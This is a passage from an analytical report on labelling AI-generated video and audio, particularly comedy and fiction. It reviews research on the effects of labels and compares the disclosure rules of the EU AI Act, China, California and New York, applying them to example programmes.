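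But knowing that a video is fake doesn't cancel its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfake videos still influenced viewers when they came with transparency warnings. A vivid scene may be easier to remember than the notice beside it, and viewers who accept that a confession is fake may still think worse of the person shown confessing. Some may also doubt the warning, with some reason, since platforms often mislabel content.

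Labelling an AI-generated picture or video can also make people less likely to believe a true claim that it accompanies. If *Will AI Take My Job?* had carried an AI label throughout, some viewers might have discounted its findings about employment, even though the accuracy of those findings did not depend on the synthetic presenter.

Rijsbosch and colleagues' review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a regulator can't learn from it whether a warning removes most of a fake's influence or hardly any. These studies also mostly concern news and misinformation. Their findings apply quite directly to *PolitStacker*, which may lower viewers' opinion of the politicians it mocks even though its makers announce that it is AI-generated. They apply less to a sitcom about invented people, where there is no false belief for the label to correct.

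### What a missing label suggests

If a platform labels some AI content, viewers may assume that everything unlabelled is real. Researchers call this an implied authenticity effect. Based partly on a study of the effect by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), Rijsbosch and colleagues warn that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that lacks one.

Some increase in trust is justified, because a missing label is weak evidence that a post is genuine. Let p be the share of posts that are deepfakes and L the share of deepfakes that the platform labels. If it never labels anything else, the share of deepfakes among the posts without labels is

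p(1 − L) / (1 − pL)

In the risk-related sample, 43 of 400 posts were deepfakes (p = 10.8%), and platforms had labelled 14 of those 43 (L = 33%). The formula gives 7.5% as the share of deepfakes among unlabelled posts, so a careful viewer should trust an unlabelled post only slightly more than a random one. The true figure would be a little higher because platforms also label other kinds of AI content. To bring the share down to 1%, platforms would have to label about 92% of the deepfakes in this sample.

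The danger is probably greatest when labels are common enough for people to rely on them but most fakes still go unlabelled, which describes the feeds of 2026 fairly well. In 2023, hardly anyone would have taken a missing label as a sign that a clip was real. If labels eventually cover about 90% of fakes, it will be sensible to draw that conclusion.

Platforms could reduce the problem by also labelling the posts they couldn't check. A notice such as "No information about how this was made" would be accurate, but it would have to appear on nearly every post, and viewers would soon stop reading it.

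### The cost of being honest

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, which found that engagement could fall when social media content carried an AI label. They point out that this could discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI.

YouTube promises that disclosing AI won't limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, and Instagram says a label doesn't in itself make a post less visible. But recommendation systems generally favour posts that people watch and share, so a post that loses viewers because of its label could also be recommended less, even if the system doesn't use the label directly. Deezer openly removes the songs it tags as AI-generated from its recommendations.

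Whether disclosure pays depends on the alternative. If a label costs a creator a share c of the audience, while hiding the use of AI brings a chance q of losing a share r, disclosure is the better choice when

c < q × r

Suppose that an AI label reduces a post's audience by 10%, and that the penalty for hiding AI use is losing half the audience. If the platform catches a third of undeclared posts, hiding loses a creator 17% of the audience on average, so declaring is the better choice. If the creator can reduce the chance of detection to one in ten by removing the metadata, the average loss is only 5%, and hiding is the better choice. A scheme with weak detection therefore penalises honest and careless creators, and mostly spares those who work to deceive.

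*Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* (Bell, 2026) reports that the loss of reach under Meta's December change applies on both Facebook and Instagram. Creators can restore a post by adding the label after being caught, so the penalty for a first offence may have little effect. Its effect will depend largely on how quickly Meta acts, since many posts get most of their views early, and on how strictly it treats repeat offenders, whose accounts it says it will stop recommending to new people. YouTube's penalties for persistent offenders include removing videos and suspending the creators from the programme through which they earn money.

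Stronger penalties also make false alarms more harmful. Instagram says its systems "may not always get this right" and lets creators ask for a review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects wider enforcement to produce more false positives. If a sketch is wrongly flagged because of heavy make-up and a smoothing filter, the comedian could lose the audience for a topical joke before anyone reads the appeal. Platforms should probably reserve these penalties for posts with a reliable mark in the file, and use a detector's uncertain result only to ask the creator a question. Instagram already does something similar when it warns creators before publication that their file contains signs of AI.

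### Does a label spoil the joke?

Of these findings, the engagement studies are the closest to entertainment, but likes and shares are a poor measure of enjoyment. People might enjoy an AI-generated sketch but be embarrassed to share it, or share it because they think it is terrible. The reviews of *No Big Deal* can't show whether labels affect enjoyment either, because all three critics knew how it was made.

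An experiment could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the scene. It would use two short comedy scenes from the same script, one filmed with actors and one generated, and show each with and without an "AI-generated" label. Each viewer would see one of the four versions, chosen at random, and rate how funny it was. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

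n = 16σ² / δ²

viewers, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings on a five-star scale have a standard deviation of one star, detecting a drop of a quarter of a star takes about 256 viewers per version, or 1,024 altogether. Comparing the size of the drop for the two scenes would take about twice as many.

The filmed scene with the false label would be the most informative of the four. If the label lowered its rating as much as the generated scene's, viewers would be reacting to the idea of AI, and producers who labelled honestly would get lower ratings however good the acting looked. If the label lowered only the generated scene's rating, it would probably be drawing attention to stiff faces and bad timing, and the drop should shrink as generators improve.

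## The European Union's labelling duty and its lighter rule for fiction and satire

Comedy makers who publish AI-generated video in the European Union may have to label it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply generators to mark the generators' output, and professional users to label deep fakes. Fiction and satire have a lighter labelling duty but are not exempt. If the European Commission's interpretation is right, the invented cast of *No Big Deal* probably counts as a deep fake and needs a discreet notice. A documentary that concealed its synthetic presenter until its last minute would break the rule.

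### Who marks and who labels

The Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally, for example to make a programme. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in their generators' output and make sure people can detect it. Minor edits such as noise reduction and small colour corrections don't need a mark. Deployers must tell people that a deep fake is artificial no later than when they first see or hear it, and can't rely on the provider's invisible mark to do this.

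The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national regulators will probably follow them until the Court rules.

Under the guidelines, the deployer is whoever decides to use AI and how to use it. A studio's employees and freelancers are not separate deployers. A company that orders an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide about AI is not a deployer, and neither is a broadcaster or platform that only distributes someone else's work. The duty also covers makers outside the EU who expect people in the EU to see the result, and posting a deep fake on the open internet is enough for it to apply.

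People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything, but they become deployers once they regularly earn money from the activity. A hobbyist whose comedy channel starts to bring in steady advertising income would therefore have to add labels. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the draft guidelines as possibly covering individuals who publish deep fakes on matters of public interest. The final guidelines exclude deep fakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity.

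This leaves a large gap, since a private person's fake of a politician can reach millions of viewers. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills it by requiring the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from what they distribute. It suggests measures such as prominently labelling realistic but false media, whether or not they were made with AI.

Anyone who supplies a complete video generator in the EU must build in marking, even if the generator is open source. This duty doesn't apply to a developer who releases only a model for others to build on.

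### Deadlines, fines and regulators

Deployers had to start labelling new deep fakes on 2 August. Providers whose generators were on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking their output. Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) trace this grace period to a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, added to the Act. The grace period may explain some of the gaps in September's test uploads to social media. Files from the generator Luma carried no machine-readable mark, which the Act still allowed if Luma's system had been on the EU market before 2 August. Repeating the test after 2 December would be a fairer check on the law.

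The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that content generated before 2 August needs no label, though the Commission encourages deployers to add one where possible. For AI-written text, the publication date also matters, so an article generated in July and published in September may need a label. The guidelines contain no such condition for video, so a clip generated in July and first shown in September seems to be exempt.

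A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A studio with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000, while a technology company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach. Garina expects much to depend on how the authorities interpret the rules.

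### What counts as a deep fake

The Act's definition covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video. The European Commission divides it into four criteria, and a deep fake must meet all of them:

1. **Resemblance.** The content is highly similar to what it simulates, though it need not be identical.
2. **Existing.** It resembles something that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed.
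3. **Subject.** It shows a person, object, place, event or "entity", which here means an animal or another living thing.
4. **False appearance.** It would wrongly seem authentic or truthful to someone.

The second criterion is much broader than the word "existing" suggests. A generated office worker who resembles nobody in particular still meets it, because such a person could exist. Dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without equipment don't meet it. DLA Piper (2026) summarises the test as whether a reasonable viewer might think the content could be real.

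The European Commission's final guidelines are slightly stricter on deployers than a "reasonable viewer" test would be. The Commission wants deployers to consider everyone they can foresee watching, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. Content that would mislead only those viewers may still be a deep fake, whether or not its maker intended to deceive anyone. However, a deployer who shows a video only to paying subscribers needn't assume that the whole public will see it.

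The fourth criterion is the most important for drama and comedy. It covers both truthfulness, meaning whether the facts are right, and authenticity, meaning whether the content is what it purports to be, including whether real people took part. Sitcom viewers know that the events are untrue, but may still wrongly believe that actors performed them.

The Commission accepts that audiences expect some artifice. Generated backgrounds and ordinary special effects are unlikely to make a film a deep fake. Fully AI-generated actors, copies of dead actors, digitally de-aged faces and simulated performances are likely to do so, because they change something essential to how people understand what they are watching. Photorealism makes this more likely but is not decisive.

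The guidelines include examples that show where the boundary lies:

| Content | Deep fake? |
|---|---|
| Mice arguing in human language about cheese | No |
| Real actors in front of a generated prairie | No |
| A copied voice for an audiobook character, with no deception about who is narrating | No |
| A news podcast with cloned voices of its usual presenters | Yes |
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes |

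The human-fruit contestants on TikTok would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason as the mice, even if their voices sound human. YouTube and Meta draw a similar boundary for their own labels, so a maker who follows those platforms' rules will often comply with EU law too.

### Fiction, satire and the word "evidently"

Article 50 sets a lighter duty for a deep fake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The maker must disclose that the work contains a deep fake, but may do so in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work.

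The European Commission defines satire and fiction broadly. Satire uses humour to criticise society, politics, business or public figures, and fiction is set in an imaginary but lifelike world. *No Big Deal*, with its hopeless investors, could be both. Other examples include a film with a digital copy of a dead actor, and generated music in the style of an existing artist.

The word "evidently" limits the lighter rule to works that viewers can recognise as the kind of work they are, so anything ambiguous gets the ordinary rule. Relevant clues are the work's style, where people encounter it and what they expect there. Exaggeration helps to identify satire, and a cinema or gaming site makes fiction easier to recognise. Realistic Holocaust scenes on social media don't qualify for the lighter rule, and neither does a synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsor's product.

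A work that is purely informative or commercial doesn't qualify either. If a deep fake is both creative and informative, the Commission says that its informative character "should always prevail", and the maker must use the ordinary label. This makes sense for a documentary with an artistic style but is awkward for news satire. *PolitStacker*, the Russian show that puts Emmanuel Macron in hair curlers, is obviously comedy, but it also comments on real news. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, it would not qualify for the lighter rule if it were made for viewers in the EU.

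That reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own definition of satire, because criticism of a politician usually tells the audience something about the politician. A more workable test would be whether viewers are likely to treat the images themselves as information. Under that test, the lighter rule would cover the hair curlers but not a plausible fake statement about the war.

The lighter rule also does not permit anyone to copy a face or voice. Even with a clear notice, a comedian who uses AI to imitate a real performer must still respect that person's rights under data protection, intellectual property and other laws.

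### Marks and detectors under the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify which marks or labels to use. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in much of that detail. The European Commission published the Code on 10 June, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since approved it as a way to demonstrate compliance. The Code provides for a review at least every two years.

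Providers who sign the Code must normally put two marks in video, images and audio: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) says C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, is the only technology that meets the requirements. Providers can later switch to a single technique if they prove it works at least as well as two. They may also keep fingerprints of their output, but not as a substitute for marking it.

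Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or regulators. The detector must show, where possible, whether its result came from metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a signed copy of the result, which a broadcaster could keep as a record after checking a comedy it wanted to buy. A provider that shuts down its detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old files.

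These rules would make marks much easier to check, but a viewer would still have to know whose detector to use. Bontcheva and colleagues describe one remedy, a "signpost" in the file that directs software to the right detector.

Detectors that work without a mark are optional. The drafters judged them too immature to meet the Act's requirements, which is consistent with the detectors' poor results on RA-Bench. Providers who offer one may restrict it to verified experts so that the public doesn't rely on doubtful results.

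The Code's rules are weaker for what happens after a file leaves the generator. Providers must forbid users from deliberately removing metadata, and must not sell tools for defeating marks. But signatories that run platforms are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata in uploads. A sitcom could therefore leave the generator with both marks and lose its metadata when uploaded to a signatory's own site.

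### Where the labels go

Deployers can use any of three free EU icons. The first reads "AI + GENERATED" and is for fully generated content. The second reads "AI + MODIFIED", and the third has only the letters "AI", to which deployers can add text or a link. In user tests, icons with a clear written label were easier to notice and understand. Signatories can design their own label as long as "AI" is its main visual element.

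This wording partly avoids the confusion that Meta caused with its single "Made with AI" label. However, producers could use "AI + MODIFIED" both for replacing an actor's face and for replacing the sky, if the results counted as deep fakes. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage deployers to add details such as "face altered", but don't require them to.

The placement rules depend on the type of work:

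| Type of work | Where and when the label appears |
|---|---|
| Ordinary video | On the picture from the start, at regular intervals where possible, and after every advertising break |
| Ordinary audio | A short spoken notice at the start, with reminders where appropriate and after interruptions, plus an icon if there is a screen |
| Fiction or satire online | On or beside the player, visible without a click |
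| Fiction or satire in a cinema, at an exhibition or on disc | On the ticket, at the entrance, in a leaflet or on the packaging |

For ordinary video, the label must be part of the picture or appear over it. It is repeated for people who join late or see only an excerpt. The rules for audio are stricter than Australia's. A European station that signed the Code and used a clone like Thy would have to tell listeners on air, not just on its website.

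The rule for fiction appears to contradict itself. The label must appear by the time of first exposure, yet the drafters list end credits as a possible place for it, when the audience has already seen the whole deep fake. End credits could give a second notice to people who want details, but a maker who relied on them alone would be taking a risk. The guidelines don't resolve the problem, because they apply the first-exposure deadline to fiction but also allow for its special circumstances.

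By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the section for providers and 192 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the avatar company Synthesia signed as providers. Signatories to the deployers' section include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the advertising group Dentsu and several news sites.

The September list omits several companies relevant to generated programmes, including ByteDance, Luma, Suno and ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs may be marking its output anyway, since *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names it as a partner in Google's transparency work. Channel 4, RTÉ and ModeLabs aren't on the list either. They must still obey the Act wherever it applies to them, and show by other means that they do. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures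 with the Code's, and warns that regulators may ask them for more information.

Meta signed only the providers' section of the code. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents signing as consistent with the labelling policy Meta announced in February 2024. But the provider commitments concern marks and detectors, so they don't require Meta to show a particular label on its users' posts.

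### Two programmes put through the tests

The answers below apply the Commission's guidance to *No Big Deal* and to a new European documentary modelled on *Will AI Take My Job?*. A regulator or court could disagree with them. The original *Dispatches* film didn't breach Article 50, because Channel 4 showed it in October 2025, before the article applied.

| Question | *No Big Deal* | Documentary with a hidden AI presenter |
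|---|---|---|
| Does the duty reach the maker? | Yes, through the worldwide upload | Yes |
| Is there a deep fake? | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Is the work evidently fiction or satire? | Yes | No |
| What does the maker owe? | A discreet notice by first exposure | A clear label from the start |
| Could the date remove the duty? | Yes, for shots generated before 2 August | No, if the presenter is newly generated |

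ModeLabs is a deployer because it used generators professionally to make the sitcom. Andrew Dickinson may be one too, since his account suggests he helped plan every shot, which is more than commissioning the work. Both are British, but they put the episode on YouTube, where they could expect viewers in the EU. YouTube is not a deployer of the video because it only hosts it.

The main doubt is whether the sitcom's cast falsely appears authentic. ModeLabs advertised the show as having no actors, so it could argue that its audience expected synthetic ones. That argument is weak for people who came across a promotional Short, and the Commission counts every audience the maker could foresee. The invented characters also look like people who could exist, and fully AI-generated actors are one of the Commission's examples. A regulator would therefore probably classify the show as a deep fake, despite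 the changing name tag and waxy faces.

The programme is a comedy, so the lighter rule applies. The Shorts should qualify too, because the Commission includes film trailers among its examples of fiction. A visible "AI" label beside the player would be enough, but a sentence in YouTube's description probably wouldn't be if viewers had to expand the text to read it. Deployers can use a platform's own labelling tool, so ModeLabs and Dickinson could have complied by declaring their use of AI when they uploaded each video, as long as YouTube then showed a clear label.

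They may not have had to do even that. The episode appeared less than six weeks after the duty began on 2 August, and ModeLabs could have generated many of its shots before then. Those shots would be exempt unless the studio substantially altered them with AI from that date onwards. Dickinson's repeated revisions make a mix of exempt and non-exempt shots quite likely. ModeLabs would need dated working files to prove which shots were exempt, so adding one notice to the whole episode would be much easier.

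The documentary is a simpler case because its presenter looks like a real reporter, and viewers of a factual programme expect that reporter to exist. The film isn't *evidently* creative, even if the producer calls it a creative experiment, because the audience wouldn't recognise the experiment until the end. The film also informs people about work, and the Commission gives priority to that purpose.

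The final reveal in a film like *Dispatches* comes too late under both the ordinary and the lighter rule, which require disclosure by the time viewers first see the generated content. An opening line such as "One person in this programme is AI-generated" would be better, but probably still not enough, because the ordinary rule requires a clear label on the deep fake itself, which would identify the presenter. The lighter rule requires a maker to disclose only that generated content exists. Such a film could therefore still test whether viewers believe a presenter they know is synthetic, but it couldn't deceive them for an hour about what the presenter is.

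If a broadcaster commissioned the documentary but had no say in the use of AI, only the production company would be the deployer. A broadcaster that helped plan the stunt would probably share responsibility.

### Has the Commission read the Act too broadly?

The Act refers to content that "resembles existing persons", which most people would take to mean particular real people. The European Commission also includes anyone who could plausibly exist, which comes close to replacing "existing" with "realistic". It justifies this by the law's purpose of reducing deception, impersonation and fraud, and argues that depictions of invented but plausible subjects can also cause these harms.

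Under the narrow reading, the documentary's producer could avoid the label by inventing the presenter's face instead of copying one, although the audience would be equally deceived. The broad reading would require a label in both cases, but it would also cover the sitcom's characters, whom nobody takes for real people. A court could limit this effect by deciding that viewers of obvious comedy don't expect its cast to be authentic. But viewers who want to know whether they are watching actors would then have no right to be told.

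The strict reading of "evidently" causes the most difficulty for deadpan comedy. A spoof news report often depends on the audience believing it for a few seconds, and an icon on the first frame could ruin the joke. The Commission accepts that the lighter rule protects freedom of expression and the arts, but says the rule must still address misinformation and manipulation. This concern is reasonable for online video, where someone can post a believable ten-second clip on its own. It is less persuasive for a late-night comedy show whose audience knows what to expect, and the guidelines allow makers to take that setting into account.

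Garina objects that too much depends on case-by-case judgement. Makers must decide for themselves whether their work is artistic enough and what disclosure is appropriate, with little detailed guidance on fiction from the Code. The Commission's approach leaves room for very different kinds of work, from films to virtual reality games. But the uncertainty about end credits affects a routine decision for television producers, and one clear example would have resolved it.

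For a small studio, this uncertainty will probably cost more than the label. The icons are free, and the Code requires less training and record-keeping from smaller organisations. About half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies, which suggests that many don't find the Code prohibitive, though those that signed may be the best prepared for it. A comedian who can't afford a lawyer can avoid most of the difficult questions by putting a visible "AI + GENERATED" icon on every realistic generated scene, but the icon may drive away some viewers.

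## Who must label under the laws of China, California and New York

European Union law divides labelling duties between the companies that supply AI generators and the professionals who use them. Chinese law also covers platforms and everyone who publishes AI-generated content online. California's main law covers companies that make AI tools and, from 2027, platforms, while New York's covers only advertisers. A generated sitcom could therefore need a visible label in China but not under either American law.

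The table compares China's labelling measures, California's AI Transparency Act and New York's law on synthetic performers:

| Who | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | Visible or audible label, and metadata | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label and free detection tool, if the generator has over a million monthly users | No duty |
| Person who publishes | Must declare AI content | No duty | No duty, except for advertisements |
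| Platform | Must check files and label them | From 2027, must look for provenance data and show it | No duty |
| Advertiser | Same as any other publisher | No duty | Must disclose synthetic performers |

### China's label and metadata

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, pictures, audio, video and virtual scenes. If a generator could confuse or mislead the public, the company that runs it must add a label that people can see or hear. The company must also record the AI origin in the file's metadata. The English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, contains no exception for fiction or satire (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025).

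China's mandatory national standard GB 45438-2025 sets out the detailed labelling rules. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates it in full. The standard's examples of services that may mislead include text-to-video and music generators, which a sitcom producer would find it hard to avoid using.

The label on a video must be text that combines "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "generated" or "synthetic". It must appear at the edge or in a corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds. The height of the letters must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, which is 54 pixels in 1080p video. Further labels in the middle or at the end are optional, so an excerpt that leaves out the opening may have no label.

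An audio label can be spoken at normal speed or played as a short, long, short, short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". The label can come at the beginning, middle or end of the audio. Few listeners would understand the rhythm without an explanation.

The metadata must state whether the content is AI-generated, which company's service made it and what reference number the company gave it. A platform that distributes the file adds its own name and number. The standard's field for data that protects the record against tampering is optional, so the record can be easier to forge than Content Credentials. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

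A label on every clip would be a nuisance in a finished programme. In an episode made of five-second shots, viewers would see the label for two seconds in every five. The measures therefore let a toolmaker supply clips without a visible label if the user asks for them. The toolmaker must explain the user's labelling duties in the service agreement and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The metadata must stay in the clips, and the user must declare the AI content when publishing it online.

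OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a review of the first ten months, reports that some companies use this exception to sell output without a visible watermark as a premium service. Others add no watermark by default in services for foreign users.

### Recorded, declared or suspected

A Chinese platform must check each upload's metadata and put a notice around the content if it finds signs of AI. The wording depends on the evidence, and the platform writes a matching value into the file:

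| What the platform finds | What the notice says | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata recording AI origin | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but a declaration by the uploader | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

Even a visible "AI-generated" label inside the picture leads only to a notice of suspicion, presumably because anyone could paste one onto genuine footage.

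When a platform relies on a detector, the "suspected" notice is more accurate than a plain "AI-generated" label, because detectors did badly on RA-Bench. But viewers may ignore the difference. OCPL found that unlabelled AI videos still circulate on the main platforms, which also wrongly flag human creators.

In May 2026 China's internet regulator ordered platforms to require a label on every short video before users can publish it. According to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026), uploaders must choose one label from a list that includes "fictional or dramatized content", "AI-generated content" and "marketing information". A promotional clip for a generated sitcom fits all three. An uploader could accurately choose "fictional or dramatized content" without disclosing that the performers are AI-generated, although the 2025 measures would still require a declaration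 of AI use.

### AI-generated short dramas

China has a separate rule for micro-dramas, the phone serials in which AI is already replacing actors. *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (Cui, 2026) reports that about 430,000 micro-dramas came out in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times the total for 2025. More than 90% of them were made with the help of AI.

An order from the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), China's broadcasting regulator, took effect on 1 September 2026. It defines a micro-drama as a series with episodes shorter than 20 minutes, whether people watch it on a phone, a television or a car screen. The order requires both the producer and the broadcaster or platform to put a notice in a conspicuous place in every AI-generated episode (Xinhuanet's Chinese text, *Micro-Drama Rules Take Effect on 1 September*, 2026).

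The order also controls what the dramas contain, sorting them into three classes by budget and subject. A series about politics, the courts or the police belongs to the strictest class even if it costs almost nothing to make. A political satirist who makes a series with AI must therefore submit a plot outline before production and obtain a permit before release. Platforms may themselves review the cheapest dramas on ordinary subjects.

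*China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang Li, 2026) reports that in November the NRTA called on platforms to put all content through full human review before release. At the rate of early 2026, platforms would have to review nearly 1,800 new series a day, which would be hard to do well.

Finding the AI-generated dramas is easier because they are so common. The detector in the earlier worked example has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If 90% of dramas were fully generated, more than 99% of its flags would be correct. But nearly half of the dramas it did not flag would also be generated, so viewers could conclude little from a missing label.

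In August, Anhui Satellite TV showed an AI-generated series about traditional culture. *AI Dramas Reach Satellite Television* (2026), a Chinese article in Xinyang Evening News, describes it as the first of its kind made entirely with AI. Experts quoted in the article want review standards that distinguish between types of AI drama.

### Chinese enforcement in 2026

In February, regulators announced a campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). A broader campaign against the misuse of AI began in April. Legal Daily's Chinese report *Campaign Against AI Misuse Has Dealt With 26,000 Accounts* (2026) lists poor labelling among several targets of the campaign's first phase. The second phase concentrated on false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, according to China.com.cn's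 Chinese report on that phase (2026).

| Announced | Main target | Accounts | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | Over 543,000 |
| May | Illegal short videos, including staged ones | Over 68,000 | Over 520,000 |
| July | AI misuse, first phase | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million |
| September | AI misuse, second phase | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million |
| September | Micro-dramas | Over 1,200 | 68,000 |

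These totals are a poor measure of how well the labelling rules work. Even the February campaign also covered fabricated stories and impersonation. The micro-drama figures concern vulgar or harmful material and copyright violations, not missing labels. AI was involved in more than 90% of the content in those cases, but also in more than 90% of all new micro-dramas, so the figures are no evidence that AI dramas break the rules more often than filmed ones.

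In April, China's cyberspace regulator also acted against toolmakers, summoning the operators of ByteDance's editing app Jianying, character app Maoxiang and generator Jimeng. Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports that the regulator ordered the operators to correct their labelling and penalised those responsible, without giving details.

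### California's duties for toolmakers

California's AI Transparency Act, which the state passed in 2024 as SB 942, became operative on 2 August 2026. An amendment, AB 853, had postponed it from January. The Act applies to companies whose generator has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is open to the public in the state. Since August, each of these companies has had to provide:

- **A free detection tool.** Anyone can use it to check whether that company's generator made or altered an image, video or audio file. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* also requires the tool to show any provenance data about the system that it finds in the file.
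- **An optional visible label.** The company must offer it, but Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that it appears only if the user chooses it.
- **A hidden disclosure.** It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as this is technically feasible, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

The hidden disclosure is therefore the only one that every file must carry. Content Credentials alone may not satisfy the requirement because people can remove them, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A company that also adds a watermark would have a stronger case that it complies.

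The Act doesn't oblige a comedian or studio to tell viewers anything. If the maker declines the visible label, a viewer who suspects that a clip is AI-generated has to know whose detection tool to use, as in the EU.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a toolmaker that ignored one duty for a year could owe about $1.8 million. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue.

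### What Californian platforms must do from 2027

Large platforms have their own duties from 1 January 2027. The policy database PolicyRisk summarises the definition as social, file-sharing, mass messaging and stand-alone search services with more than two million unique monthly users. They must check whether content carries provenance data in a widely adopted standard, tell users when such data is available and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly removing the data. This last duty could make a big difference, since all eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test removed the Content Credentials from the test video.

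Unlike China, California doesn't require platforms to label content they only suspect is AI-generated. This protects film-makers from unreliable detectors, but it also lets people avoid the notice by removing the hidden disclosure before uploading.

California will bar download sites from knowingly offering its residents generators that don't add the required disclosures. Mayer Brown says this applies even to free downloads, so it covers open-source models. The rule should make such generators harder to find, although a skilled user may still be able to disable the disclosure in a downloaded model. Later rules cover makers of cameras and other recording devices.

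The Act exempts services that offer only television, streaming, films, games or interactive experiences that their users didn't make. An episode of an AI-generated sitcom on such a service would not trigger the platform duties, but the same episode on YouTube probably would.

### Advice to American stations, and the missing federal rule

In *California's AI Warning to Broadcasters*, the broadcast lawyer Gregg Skall (2026) advises stations to do more than California's Act requires. He recommends that every station using AI adopt a policy on disclosure, consent and compensation. He also recommends that stations obtain certifications from programme suppliers and advertisers about their use of AI. He first suggested this in February and argues that the spread of state laws has made it more urgent.

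The advice is sensible for a station that buys comedy, because the producer knows which faces and voices AI generated and the station often can't find out. But the audience won't see the certificate, so the station would still have to decide what to say on air.

Federal law offers little guidance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, has proposed that stations add a disclaimer to political advertisements that use AI. The proposal would not cover a sitcom, even if the FCC adopted it. Radio Online's *NAB Pans FCC's Proposed AI Disclaimer for Political Ads* reports that the National Association of Broadcasters feared unintended consequences. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (August 2026) described federal efforts as still in early stages, which suggests that the proposal had not become a rule.

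### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law took effect on 9 June 2026. A business that creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer that it actually knows is in it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that a synthetic performer is a digital figure, made or altered with generative AI or another algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any identifiable person. The invented cast of *No Big Deal* would fit this definition. The definition excludes digital copies of famous actors, although other laws may protect those actors' likenesses.

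The duty applies whether or not anyone is deceived. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that the presence of a synthetic performer is enough, even if the advertisement is otherwise truthful. This makes the rule easier to apply than the EU's test of whether content falsely appears authentic. However, Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "conspicuous" or "performer", so a generated crowd behind a real actor might need a disclosure.

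The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) lists three exceptions to New York's law. Advertisements for films, series, games and similar works are exempt if their use of a synthetic performer is consistent with its use in the work. The law also exempts audio-only advertisements and the use of AI solely to translate a human performer's speech. CADA's cloned host could therefore have read radio commercials in New York without a disclosure.

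Stations that only broadcast other people's advertisements do not have to disclose. The New York State Broadcasters Association, which helped draft the law, presents this as an important safeguard in *Governor Hochul Signs “Synthetic Performers” AI Legislation Into Law With Broadcast Protections* (2025).

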